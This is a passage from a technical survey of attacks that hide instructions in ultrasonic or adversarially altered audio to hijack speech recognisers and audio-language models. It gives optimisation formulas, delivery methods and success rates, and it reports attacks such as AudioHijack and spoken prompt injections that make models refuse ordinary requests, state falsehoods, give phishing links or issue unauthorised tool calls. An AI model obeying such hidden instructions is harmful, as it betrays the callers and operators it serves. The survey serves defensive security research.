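
The researchers tested the sounds in simulation on 29,150 spoken commands that they had not used in the search. With δ limited to a fifth of full amplitude, one sound turned 649 of the commands into "open the door". Removing that limit, so that δ could reach full amplitude, raised the number to 18,946, or 65%. A second sound made the recogniser output nothing for 94% of the commands. An attacker plays the two in sequence, so that the first replaces the start of the user's request and the second erases the rest, including any attempt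 to correct the mistake. The transmitter starts automatically when it detects the user's voice, with an average delay of 27 milliseconds at four metres.

In physical tests at four metres, plain ultrasonic commands failed in all 120 attempts to override speech, as did perturbations designed without a model of how ultrasound changes on its way into the recording. VRIFLE, which uses such a model, succeeded in all 120. It also worked every time at distances up to nine metres, and 88.7% of the time at ten. These tests used only 40 spoken commands at each distance, so the 65% success rate in the larger simulation is probably a better guide to how often it would override arbitrary speech. The range from an ordinary loudspeaker was about 20 cm.

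VRIFLE has a more serious limitation against commercial products, because Li and colleagues needed access to the recogniser's internals. Their target was DeepSpeech2, a design from the mid-2010s, and they describe the same attack on a closed recogniser as an unsolved problem. A perturbation made for one phone also lost much of its effect on some others, succeeding 94% of the time on a Pixel 3a XL but only 32% on an iPhone 14 Pro.

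Li and colleagues considered using a laser, which can make a microphone produce a voice signal without any sound. Its range is up to 110 metres, according to Liu and colleagues, but it needs a clear line of sight to the microphone and leaves a visible spot. Other researchers have injected voices magnetically through wireless chargers, from no more than 5 cm away, and through power lines.

### Sirens' Whisper: measuring the channel and inverting it

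Long prompts must reach the recording with less distortion than short commands. For Sirens' Whisper, Ling and colleagues measured how the path from loudspeaker to recording distorts a voice, then applied the opposite distortion before playing the audio. They used ordinary loudspeakers and frequencies from 17 to 22 kHz.

To measure the path, the researchers shifted test tones from 0 to 5 kHz up into the near-ultrasonic band, played each one and examined the recording. The path changes a tone's strength and adds tones at other frequencies. They recorded these effects in a matrix, M, where each entry gives the strength with which one input frequency appears at one output frequency. They averaged the matrix over several devices and rooms because an attacker usually won't know the victim's microphone.

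If X is the spectrum the attacker sends, M·X predicts the spectrum in the recording. The attacker wants M·X to equal W, the spectrum of the spoken prompt. In principle this only requires multiplying W by the inverse of M. But where the path lets very little through, the inverse calls for an enormous boost, which amplifies every error in the measurements. Ling and colleagues instead solve

minimise over X: ‖M·X − W‖² + λ‖X‖²

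The first term measures how far the recording would be from the intended speech, and the second penalises large boosts. With one frequency, M is a single number g, and the solution is X = g·W/(g² + λ). If g is 0.1 and W is 1, exact inversion would play the frequency at strength 10. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives 5, so the frequency arrives at half its intended strength. λ hardly affects a frequency that already passes well, with g = 1.

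The matrix handles each frequency independently. This is accurate for the part of the microphone's output that reproduces the voice, but not for the distortion term, in which the voice's frequencies mix with one another. The correction is therefore approximate, though the results suggest it is good enough for a modern recogniser.

The wording of the prompt needed as much work as the sound. Many automatically generated jailbreaks end in strings of text fragments that cannot be pronounced. When Ling and colleagues had two such jailbreaks read aloud, the recogniser's word error rate was often above 75%. Their own prompts wrap the forbidden request in a structured template and add a short ending. They tuned the ending on an open model, allowing only pronounceable text, and added noise during tuning so that the prompt would still work if a few words were misheard. The whole prompt had to fit within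 the time limits of voice interfaces, typically under a minute.

### What the sound achieved and what the words achieved

The main tests used 50 harmful requests, played from a loudspeaker one metre from an iPhone 14 Pro in a quiet room. A cloud recogniser transcribed the recordings, and the researchers gave the transcripts to the text models. They therefore tested their own cascade of recogniser and text model, not the companies' voice products. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

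On the three commercial text models, the highest non-refusal rates were 94% for GLM-4-Air and 78% for both DeepSeek and Grok-4. Ling and colleagues also sent the recordings directly to two end-to-end models, where the non-refusal rates were 98% for GLM-4-Voice and 58% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

These rates depend on both getting the words into the recording unheard and getting the model to comply. To separate the two, the researchers removed parts of the prompt while sending it the same way. The table shows the share of requests that each commercial model did not refuse, for prompts tuned on one open model, Llama 3.1.

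| Target | Full prompt | Without the tuned ending | Without the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.089 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.111 |
| Grok-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.178 |

Most of the persuasion came from the template. The tuned ending mattered a great deal on DeepSeek but hardly at all on the other two models. Older jailbreaks also worked over the same path if they could be read aloud. The best version of one, AutoDAN, scored 0.82 on both DeepSeek and Grok-4, slightly higher than the researchers' own prompts.

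Ultrasonic delivery seems to have lost very little of the prompt. In tests with background noise, the recogniser's word error rate was between 2 and 4%. Ling and colleagues also compared typed and ultrasonic prompts on four open models. When they tuned the prompt on the model they were attacking, the two non-refusal rates differed by at most 0.07, and the ultrasonic rate was higher on two of the four models. Grok-4's drop to 0.178 without the template therefore probably means that it received the request and refused it.

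This matters for voice agents because an agent has no reason to refuse many harmful requests. An attacker who wants to cancel someone's appointment has to deliver the instruction accurately but doesn't need a jailbreak template. Ling and colleagues expect their method to work for such commands, but they did not test it on an agent with tools.

Distance had almost no effect. Grok-4's non-refusal rate was 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four, a difference of one request in 50, and an appendix to the paper gives 0.76 for both. This is surprising because the square law predicts that the recovered voice will be at least 16 times weaker at four metres than at one. The signal recorded at one metre must have been much stronger than necessary. Turning the loudspeaker to the side of the microphone reduced the rate to 0.70, and recorded noise from offices, parks, restaurants and streets left it between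 0.72 and 0.78.

The choice of recording device also mattered little. The Redmi Note 12 was the weakest of the three devices against Grok-4, but on GLM-4-Air it matched the iPhone at 0.92, while the Hikvision microphone reached 0.82.

VRIFLE and Sirens' Whisper each used a loudspeaker made by HiVi, but VRIFLE reached only about 20 cm with it. VRIFLE had the harder task of overriding a person who was speaking, and it used a carrier of about 25 kHz, above its loudspeaker's 20 kHz rating. Sirens' Whisper kept to frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers play better but that some people can hear.

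### How inaudible is "inaudible"?

Zhang and colleagues, who built DolphinAttack, tried to keep their commands out of the 18 to 20 kHz range because children can hear it. Several later attacks use this range or lower frequencies, and the evidence that people won't notice them varies in quality.

| Attack | Frequencies | Grounds for calling it inaudible |
|---|---|---|
| LipRead (Roy, Shen and colleagues) | carrier at 40 kHz | leak 5–10 dB below the standard hearing threshold |
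| NUIT (Xia and colleagues) | 16–22 kHz | assumption that people hear little above 16 kHz |
| VRIFLE (Li and colleagues) | carrier at about 25 kHz | carrier above the limit of hearing |
| SUAD (Liu and colleagues) | carrier at 21 kHz | carrier above the limit of hearing |
| Sirens' Whisper (Ling and colleagues) | 17–22 kHz | listening test with 32 adults |

An attack can be audible even when its carrier is above 20 kHz. SUAD's formula describes ordinary amplitude modulation, so with a 21 kHz carrier, a 3 kHz component of the voice also appears at 18 kHz. VRIFLE leaves a wider margin above the audible range, but Li and colleagues warn that air is slightly nonlinear and makes the command audible if the power is high enough. They ran a study with 140 students, but it measured how people react when an assistant answers late, and only 11 suspected an attack.

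Ling and colleagues tested directly whether people could hear the hidden prompt. Their 32 listeners, aged 21 to 63, sat about a metre from a loudspeaker playing at about 70 decibels. They heard two labelled samples of the same background recording, one with the hidden prompt and one without, and then said which of the two a third sample matched. Average accuracy was between 0.475 and 0.525 across five backgrounds, and 0.521 in the quietest, where guessing would give 0.5. The listeners also rated how different the two samples sounded, and their average ratings were at least 4.92 out of 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable.

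This is good evidence that most adults would not notice the attack. Nobody under 21 took part, so the test did not measure whether children and teenagers, who hear high frequencies best, would notice it. A few people with unusually good hearing would also barely raise the average. If one listener in 32 had been right every time and the others had guessed, the expected score would have been 0.516. With two such listeners it would have been 0.531.

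Ling and colleagues report a signal level of about 70 decibels at one metre, whereas the Apple Watch attacked in 2017 needed about 106 for perfect recognition. Their signal therefore had roughly one-sixtieth of the sound pressure, and by the square law the recovered voice would be about 4,000 times weaker. Different microphones and lower frequencies may account for some of the gap, and a sound meter built for ordinary noise could read too low near 20 kHz. Ling and colleagues do not discuss the gap. If the signal was louder in the attacks on phones than in the listening test, the test would be less reassuring. Repeating it with teenagers, in a silent room and at the level used for the attack, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

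## Instructions hidden in audible sound

An attacker can also hide an instruction in audible sound. Listeners hear a song, a meeting or a voice in a slightly echoing room, but the model outputs text that nobody in the recording spoke. This adversarial audio doesn't require an ultrasonic loudspeaker or a flaw in the microphone, and an attacker can send it as an ordinary file. Making it usually requires detailed knowledge of the model.

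### Nudging a waveform towards a chosen output

The attacker starts with a recording, x, and a target text, y, that they want the model to output. The recording is a list of numbers, 32,000 of them for two seconds of audio at 16 kHz. The attacker runs the model on the recording and computes the error ℓ, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. The error falls from 6.9 to 0.1 as that probability rises from 0.1% to 90%.

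The attacker then needs to know how each of the 32,000 samples affects the error. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, so anyone with its internals can work backwards through the chain and find all 32,000 effects, which together form the gradient, in a single pass. Where the gradient is positive, lowering the sample slightly reduces the error, and where it is negative, raising the sample slightly does. The attacker moves every sample a little in the direction that reduces the error, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. An attacker without the internals could test the samples one at a time, but 5,000 steps on this clip would take 160 million runs of the model. Some methods estimate the gradient with fewer runs, but they are less accurate.

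Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, wrote the problem for a speech recogniser as

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

Here δ is the change, f is the recogniser, and c weights the error against the size of the change. The condition limits the peak loudness of the change relative to that of the recording. Carlini and Wagner started with a generous limit τ, found a solution, lowered τ and repeated the process until they could find no more solutions.

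The attack targeted DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser that gives a probability to every character 50 times a second. A letter may fill one of these time slots or several, so the same phrase can fit them in many ways. The error that the attack tries to reduce is calculated from the combined probability of all these ways. In a test on 100 speech recordings, each with ten wrong transcripts as targets, the attack produced the exact target every time. On average, the change was 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak amplitude was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's.

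Some targets need a larger change than others. Turning classical music into a sentence took a change only 20 decibels below the music. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took a smaller change than producing any sentence, more than 45 decibels below the speech. Erasing words is easier than creating them, which may also help explain why VRIFLE's silencing sound worked more often than its command. Carlini and Wagner also tried a shortcut that works on images, taking one big step along the gradient, but it failed to produce a chosen phrase. The recogniser's response is too nonlinear for the first gradient to stay accurate over a large step, so the attacker has to recompute it after each small one.

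### From noise to songs

Two years earlier, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) had made commands that sounded like noise. In one version, a program removed details of speech that people rely on but recognisers ignore. Phones running Google's recogniser recognised 60% of these garbled commands and 85% of normal ones, while people recruited online understood 41% and 81%. The other version relied on knowledge of the internals of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and people understood the commands in only 1 of 377 attempts. At first these sounds worked only when fed to Sphinx as audio files. To make one work through a loudspeaker, the researchers played and re-recorded it throughout the optimisation, which took 32 hours for a single command. Sphinx then recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away.

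Carlini and Wagner's recordings sounded much more natural, but they stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each alter the sound by more than the tiny change that carries the command. In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid commands in songs and added random noise during the optimisation so that the commands would survive these alterations. From 1.5 metres, the open-source recogniser Kaldi got 60 to 96% of the commands' words right, depending on the loudspeaker. The versions for playing aloud needed a much larger change, with about 70% of the song's power, compared with at most 4% when the researchers fed the file straight to Kaldi. None of 204 listeners made out a word of any command, though on average 65% noticed something abnormal in the versions for playing aloud.

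### Steering the answer instead of the transcript

An audio-language model's answer depends on both the recording and the user's request. Chen and colleagues designed their attack, AudioHijack, for an outsider who can alter the recording but cannot see or change the request. They rejected mixing a spoken instruction into the recording because the user might hear it and some models do not follow spoken instructions. They also rejected making the recording's vectors match those of a written instruction, because these models represent sound and text too differently for that to work reliably.

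AudioHijack alters a recording to control how the model begins its answer. A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own answer so far, so if it begins by agreeing to run a certain search, it is then likely to run it. The attack can also aim to make the model produce the tool call itself, in the structured format that the surrounding software executes.

In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

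minimise over x̂: average over u of ℓ(M(x̂, u), r) + α · ‖x̂ − x∗h₀‖ + β · max(κ − W, 0)

Here x̂ is the altered recording, M the model, u a user's request and r the answer the attacker wants. The second term keeps x̂ close to x∗h₀, the original recording with natural reverberation added. The third applies when W, the model's attention to the recording, falls below κ. The constants α and β weight these two terms.

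Computing the gradient is difficult for models that use discrete tokens, because a slightly changed sound usually still rounds to the same codebook entry. The output then doesn't change at all, so the gradient gives no direction. A standard remedy is to pretend during the backward pass that the rounding never happened, but here the vectors before and after it have different lengths. Chen and colleagues give every codebook entry a weight that depends on its distance d from the sound vector:

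weight of entry k ∝ exp((g_k − d_k)/T)

The term g_k is a small random number, and T controls how evenly the weight spreads over the entries. Suppose there are two entries, at distances 1 and 2, with T = 1 and no random term. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If a change to the sound shifts the distances to 1.1 and 1.9, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31. The model would still pick the first entry, but the change in weights shows that the sound has moved towards the second. AudioHijack uses the real choice when it runs the model forwards and the weights when it works backwards, so the attacker gets a usable gradient without changing how the model behaves.

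The attacker also doesn't know what the user will request. A recording optimised for one request often failed with another, and when it did, the model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one) had shifted to the request. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each recording over 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. They also added the attention term, which penalises the recording until it draws enough attention.

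In tests on Voxtral Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, recordings optimised for a single pair of typed and spoken requests succeeded with unseen requests at rates from 0.18 to 0.65, depending on the behaviour the attacker wanted. Optimising for many requests raised all the rates above 0.77. The attention term added another 0.01 to 0.14, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests.

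AudioHijack disguises the change as an echo, because adding δ directly to a recording tends to leave an electronic hiss. It cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with a short filter, which adds delayed and weakened copies of the sound, much as the walls of a room do. The filters start as the measured echo of a real room, and the optimisation then adjusts them. Finally, the software blends the edges of the pieces and restores the original loudness.

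For speech, the remaining difference was 29 decibels below the signal, compared with 22 for the better of two additive methods. A standard estimate of perceived speech quality rose from 2.2 to 3.2. Music hid the changes well because it already contains reverberation. These figures compare the altered recording with an echoing version of the original, so they leave out the echo itself. Chen and colleagues ran no listening test. They base their claim that the attack is imperceptible on its resemblance to ordinary reverberation, which a user may notice without finding suspicious.

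### Thirteen models, and where the attack weakened

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models claim that they could not process the audio, refuse an ordinary request, state a falsehood, give a phishing link, take on a persona or misuse a tool. They tested tool misuse only on the three models that supported tools. On unseen requests, the average success rate across models ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the behaviour. Three language models judged whether an answer showed the intended behaviour. Tool misuse counted as a success only if the attacked model made a valid call with the right tool and details.

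The attack was much weaker on SpeechGPT, a model from 2023, where it succeeded only 15 to 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the two other models that use discrete tokens. A small vocabulary gives the attacker fewer token sequences to choose from, and a subtle change is less likely to move a sound from one codebook entry to another. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model, and the researchers did not test the effect of vocabulary size in isolation.

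The attack was also weaker in long recordings. The researchers altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that it could not process the audio. The success rate fell from 0.97 for a one-minute clip to 0.76 at five minutes and 0.58 at ten, as the unaltered audio took up more of the model's attention. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 0.89. Altering more audio is therefore an easy remedy for an attacker who has access to a whole meeting recording, but not for one who controls only a short remark in the meeting.

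Very short recordings leave too little room for the change. On Voxtral Mini, every behaviour succeeded at least 75% of the time with 10 seconds of cover audio, and at least 63% with 7.5 seconds. On two data-centre graphics processors, optimising the 15-second segment took from 32 minutes in the one-minute clip to 107 minutes in the ten-minute clip. That is slow for an attack during a live call, but it hardly matters for a recording the attacker can prepare in advance and reuse.

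### The Azure and Mistral tests

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings made on their own computers to three commercial models offered by Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. For each behaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had worked locally. The table gives the share that also worked through the companies' interfaces.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
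|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it cannot process the audio | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuse an ordinary request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| State a falsehood | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Give a phishing link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Take on a persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuse a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The published rates are somewhat higher than an attacker would get with untested recordings, because the remote tests used only recordings that had already worked locally. About 85% of tool-misuse attempts succeeded on the local versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. If recordings that fail locally also fail remotely, the remote rates for unselected recordings would be about 50% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 56% for Voxtral Mini. A careful attacker would select recordings in the same way, though, so the published rates fairly reflect that attacker's chances.

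The first two columns show attacks on models that the researchers also had on their own machines, though they did not know how each company's software presents tools to its model. Voxtral Small is a better test of transfer. It shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different and much larger language model, and every behaviour worked less often on it than on Voxtral Mini. The success rate fell most for phishing links, probably because one wrong character ruins a web address, while a refusal still works if the wording changes.

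The researchers supplied the tools themselves, using the same definitions as in their local tests. They therefore showed that commercially hosted models will issue unauthorised tool calls, but they did not attack a working customer-service line, where the business might check each tool call before executing it.

### How much of the model does the attacker need?

AudioHijack requires full access to the internals of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues say that the attack still transfers poorly between model families, and they leave it to future work to explore attacks that use only a model's responses.

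An attacker may need only a published component of the model, however. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model, using only its audio encoder, which comes from the Whisper recogniser. They recorded a synthetic voice speaking the target command and stored the encoder's output. They then searched for a single small change that, when added to any speech, would push the encoder's output towards the stored one. In effect, the language model receives vectors close to those the spoken command would produce.

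The same change worked on speakers and recordings not used in the search. Averaged over three collections of speech, the model's transcript exactly matched a command to unlock a door 92.6% of the time. The rate for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was 72.8%, counting common misspellings of the name as matches. Random noise of the same strength never worked. Skipping the language model also halved the memory the optimisation needed and made it 3.7 times faster.

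Ziv and colleagues argue that many commercial systems may combine a public encoder with a private language model, and that their attack would work on those systems. They tested only Qwen2-Audio, so they did not show that the sound works on another model with the same encoder. The results on Voxtral Small suggest that a shared encoder helps but does not guarantee success. Ziv and colleagues also measured success by the transcript, and a model that wrongly transcribes a command to unlock a door does not necessarily try to unlock it.

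### Through the air

Both AudioHijack and the encoder attack delivered the altered sound as a digital file, so neither tested playing it near a caller's phone.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested playback through the air in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They used access to Qwen2-Audio's internals to optimise short noises that would make it output one of three phrases: a wake phrase, a request to delete calendar events and a request to send money. When given to the model as files, two- and four-second noises worked every time for all three phrases. They then played a four-second noise from a Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

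A noise optimised in the ordinary way never worked after this trip. The researchers then randomly distorted the noise at each optimisation step, so that it had to work despite the distortions. Shifting it in time did not help, with or without added background noise. Shifting it and erasing random frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and combining all three distortions raised it to 100%. Erasing bands probably helps because a small loudspeaker and a phone microphone weaken some frequencies much more than others, and a noise that depends on a few frequencies fails if the loudspeaker cannot reproduce them.

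The 100% success rate covers ten outputs that the model generated with different random seeds, so it is weak evidence about other rooms, phones or loudspeakers. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report the distance. Nobody was speaking during the targeted attack, which makes it easier than overriding a caller. The noise had no cover audio and could reach a tenth of the maximum amplitude, and the researchers report no listening test. The model had no tools, so success meant only that it output the phrase. Modest changes to the recorded noise's sampling rate stopped it from working, which is a bad sign for an attack that has to cross a phone line. In the attacker's favour, the wake phrase still worked every time when the researchers told the model to ignore background noise.

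Disrupting a conversation takes less precision than controlling it, because any wrong transcript will do. Sadasivan and colleagues also played noise alongside recorded speech, and in their examples Qwen2-Audio transcribed sentences that bore little relation to the originals. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a similar effect on a speech recogniser, using speech played from a loudspeaker to smartphones indoors. The recogniser got 7% of the words wrong when the speech was unaltered and 78% when it was adversarial. An attacker could use this to make a voice agent useless to a caller, but not to choose what the agent does.

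### Closed models

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can still disguise ordinary speech and hope that the model recognizes it better than the user does. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SUAD, tested this on 11 models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI. They mixed a disguised instruction into a recording of a user making a different request. The instruction began with words that imitated a system notice or a change of task. They used another language model to judge from the answers and simulated tool calls whether the attack had worked.

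The hidden instruction succeeded 69.1% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 49.6% on GPT-4o-audio, averaged over ten kinds of disguise that included simulated ultrasonic attacks. Among the audible disguises, an instruction in a foreign language worked 90.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 82.5% on GPT-4o-audio. One that imitated background noise worked 74% and 45% of the time, and a whispered one worked 16% and 4.5% of the time. The foreign-language attack is hidden only from users who don't speak the language, and anyone nearby would still notice a second voice.

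Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 11 models and also one of the most capable. It carried out 93% of ordinary requests correctly when there was no attack. The least vulnerable, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed the hidden instruction 27% of the time but carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly. It may have resisted more attacks only because it understands speech poorly. If so, better speech recognition will make this kind of attack easier unless developers also teach models whose instructions to follow.

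A later test found much lower rates. *Render Before Reading* (2026) converted written prompt injections into plain synthetic speech. On OpenAI's GPT-Audio mini, the injections succeeded 1.3% of the time as speech and 27.3% as text. On Qwen3.5 Omni plus, the spoken injections succeeded 15.8% of the time. This test used different models and attacks from the one by Liu and colleagues, and it also delivered the user's request differently. In *Render Before Reading*, the trusted instructions were text and only the untrusted material was audio, so a model could tell them apart by their form. Liu and colleagues put the user's request and the attacker's instruction in the same recording, which is closer to what a telephone agent receives.

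## What a phone call does to hidden sound

The adversarial recordings described so far reached the model as files, or through a loudspeaker and a microphone. A sound on a phone call also has to cross a network designed to carry intelligible speech using little bandwidth. The network cuts off high frequencies, compresses the rest and loses some of it on the way. Ultrasound can't cross a traditional phone call, but speech that a microphone has recovered from ultrasound can. Whether adversarial audio survives the call is harder to predict, because that depends on the codec and on whether the attacker prepared for it.

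### What the line carries

*Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988), an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard still listed as in force, defines G.711, the codec of traditional digital telephony. G.711 takes 8,000 samples a second and stores each in eight bits, for a total of 64 kilobits a second (kbit/s). The 256 possible values lie close together for quiet sounds and far apart for loud ones, so rounding changes a sample by at most about 3%, except in the quietest passages. That is small for speech, but the changes Carlini and Wagner hid in their recordings also peaked at only about 3%.

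Mobile networks and internet calls use codecs that compress more heavily, and some of them carry a wider range of frequencies.

| Codec | Typical use | Highest frequency | Bit rate (kbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | landlines, links between networks | 4 kHz | 64 |
| G.711.1 | wideband extension of G.711 | 7 kHz | 80–96 |
| AMR | older mobile calls | 4 kHz | 4.75–12.2 |
| AMR-WB | "HD voice" mobile calls | 7 kHz | 6.6–23.85 |
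| EVS | newer mobile calls | up to 20 kHz | 5.9–128 |
| Opus | web calls, messaging apps | up to 20 kHz | 6 and above |

These are the highest frequencies each codec can carry, but a particular call may not reach them. *RTP Payload Format for the Opus Speech and Audio Codec* (Spittka, Vos and Valin, 2015), a document from the internet standards body IETF, recommends 8 to 12 kbit/s for narrowband speech in Opus, 16 to 20 for wideband speech and 28 to 40 for full-band speech. The best results for adversarial audio, discussed later in this section, come from higher bit rates.

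Browsers make live calls with a set of standards called WebRTC. *WebRTC Audio Codec and Processing Requirements* (Valin and Bran, 2016) requires all WebRTC software to support both Opus and G.711. It recommends offering Opus first whenever the software can handle more than 8,000 samples a second. G.711 lets web calls connect to older phone systems, and calls that do so have the same 4 kHz limit as a landline.

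A single call can pass through several codecs. A mobile phone may send wideband speech to its network, which converts it to G.711 for the business's phone provider. The provider's software may then convert it to 16 kHz for the recogniser. This last conversion adds samples but can't restore the frequencies that G.711 removed. The narrowest link on the route limits which frequencies reach the recogniser, and each compression adds its own errors.

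Packets also go missing. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) describes a loss of up to 2% as normal. If each packet holds 20 milliseconds of sound, a 2% loss is one packet a second. The receiving software fills each gap with a guess based on the surrounding sound, and people rarely notice. But a four-second adversarial sound occupies 200 packets, and if losses are independent, the chance that all of them arrive at that loss rate is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. An attacker therefore needs a sound that still works with a few packets missing.

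Before any of this, the caller's device processes the sound. Valin and Bran recommend that WebRTC software cancel echoes and adjust speech to a standard loudness. This adjustment might turn up a faint hidden command that arrives while the caller is silent. Most phones also suppress background noise, usually by turning down frequencies where the sound is steady. That would probably damage a hiss-like adversarial sound more than a recovered voice, which has the rhythm of speech.

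### Ultrasound on a call

A narrowband call carries sound only up to 4 kHz and a wideband call up to about 7 kHz, so neither can carry a voice modulated onto a 25 kHz carrier. Even at their widest bandwidth, the Opus and EVS codecs stop at 20 kHz, where ultrasound begins.

Near-ultrasound is a partial exception. *Opus Recommended Settings*, a guide from the codec's developers, lists about 16 kbit/s as enough for a voice recording with frequencies up to 20 kHz. A web call could therefore carry a signal at 17 to 20 kHz if the caller's microphone and software let it through. But the signal would still be near-ultrasound when it arrived, and it has to be squared to recover the voice. Microphones square signals slightly, but the agent's end of the call has no microphone. The agent's software would normally remove everything above 8 kHz when it converted the audio for the recogniser.

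Ultrasound can reach the agent only if the caller's microphone first converts it to speech frequencies. The microphone comes before the codec, so when its nonlinearity recovers a voice, the codec transmits that voice as ordinary speech. The phone company can't filter out the attack by limiting the bandwidth, because the voice is already within the range that calls carry.

An ultrasonic attack through a phone call needs a loudspeaker within range of the caller's microphone. The victim is an innocent caller, and the attacker is in the same room, has left a device there or controls a loudspeaker the caller owns. Someone attacking the agent from their own phone doesn't need ultrasound, because they can speak or play a recording. The attacker also has to wait for the caller to stop talking. In tests by Li, Zeng and colleagues, ordinary speech garbled almost every character of a plain ultrasonic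 command.

Once the command is on the line, anyone listening at the other end hears it as a voice, and a recording of the call preserves it. Many phones also play a little of the microphone's sound back through the earpiece, so the caller might hear the command faintly.

Researchers have sent a recovered voice over a real call at least once, when Yan and colleagues used SurfingAttack to hold a conversation through someone else's phone. The listener was a person, so the demonstration does not show how accurately a recogniser would transcribe such a voice after a phone codec had compressed it. In the other ultrasonic experiments described above, the sound went to an assistant on the device or into a recording, not to a voice agent at the far end of a phone line.

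A narrowband call may even help the attacker by removing evidence. Ultrasonic commands leave behind low-frequency distortion, but the call carries almost nothing below 300 Hz, so most of that distortion never reaches the agent's operator.

### When software drops samples

High-frequency sound can also become speech through aliasing, without any effect from the microphone, if a programmer reduces the sample rate without filtering the audio first. Suppose a web call delivers 48,000 samples a second and the recogniser needs 16,000. The correct method is to filter out everything above 8 kHz, which removes a 19 kHz tone, and then keep every third sample.

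A careless programmer might skip the filter and just keep every third sample. The samples that remain are 1/16,000 of a second apart, so sample number n of the tone is

cos(2π · 19,000 · n/16,000) = cos(2πn + 2π · 3,000 · n/16,000) = cos(2π · 3,000 · n/16,000)

The term 2πn is a whole number of turns, so it has no effect, and the result is exactly a 3 kHz tone, in the middle of the speech band. Keeping every sixth sample, to get the 8,000 samples a second of a narrowband call, also gives a 3 kHz tone.

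Other frequencies near 19 kHz fold down in the same way, so a voice shifted up by the right amount would come back as a voice. This attack would not need a microphone's nonlinearity to square the signal, and its sound could be much quieter than in attacks that do. The sound would still have to survive the codec and the caller's phone, and of the two phones Ling and colleagues tested, only the Redmi kept near-ultrasound in its recordings. Standard audio libraries include the filter that prevents this folding, and none of the studies discussed here found a working agent without it. A developer can check for the filter by playing a high tone into the system and seeing whether a low one comes out.

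### Adversarial audio on phone lines before language models

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack designed for phone calls, meant to protect dissidents whose governments transcribe calls automatically. The title comes from one of the results, in which a speech recogniser transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville".

The method needs no knowledge of the recogniser. It splits a recording into its component frequencies, deletes the weakest and rebuilds the sound, on the reasoning that people ignore these faint components but recognisers depend on them. If the recogniser still gets the words right, the program deletes more, and if not, it puts some back. Finding the smallest deletion that works takes no more than 15 queries. The attacker can't choose which wrong words the recogniser produces.

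Abdullah and colleagues tried this on recordings of 1,000 common English words. All five recognisers they tested eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong, at distortion levels where the researchers considered the speech still comprehensible. Google's model for phone audio tolerated more distortion than its standard one, which suggests that training on degraded calls gives some protection.

The researchers then sent successful recordings to an iPhone 6 over AT&T's mobile network and through Twilio, a company that connects software to the phone system. Many still produced wrong transcripts after the call. Recordings with deleted frequencies remained effective more often than those made with a second version of the attack, which split the sound into patterns calculated from the recording itself.

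The test was unusual in using a real mobile call, but its goal of causing wrong transcripts was easy to reach. A bad line also causes them, so some of the errors may have come from the call alone. By the researchers' measure, sending audio over the mobile network distorted it almost three times as much as one version of the attack did. The attack was also slightly more noticeable than they concluded. Sixty-one people listened to an altered conversation over the phone, and their accuracy was 90% on the altered parts and 98% on the rest. The researchers counted this as no difference because its p-value of 0.024 missed their strict threshold of 0.01, but it would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

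Two years later, Kassis and Hengartner tried to fool the kind of voice check some banks use to verify callers. One model compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, and another tries to detect synthetic speech. The researchers generated speech in the victim's voice and altered it slightly so that both models would accept it. They calculated the change using their own models and relied on it also working against the target. The best version succeeded 93.6% of the time when the audio was sent directly, as from a banking app.

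To prepare for a call, they first ran the synthetic speech x through the codec, which gives η(x), and calculated the change δ on that. They then added δ to the original x and sent the sum. This works if

η(x + δ) ≈ η(x) + δ

The codec has to distort the altered speech just as it distorts the unaltered speech, and leave the small change intact. Codecs do not generally do this, because what they discard depends on an analysis of the whole sound.

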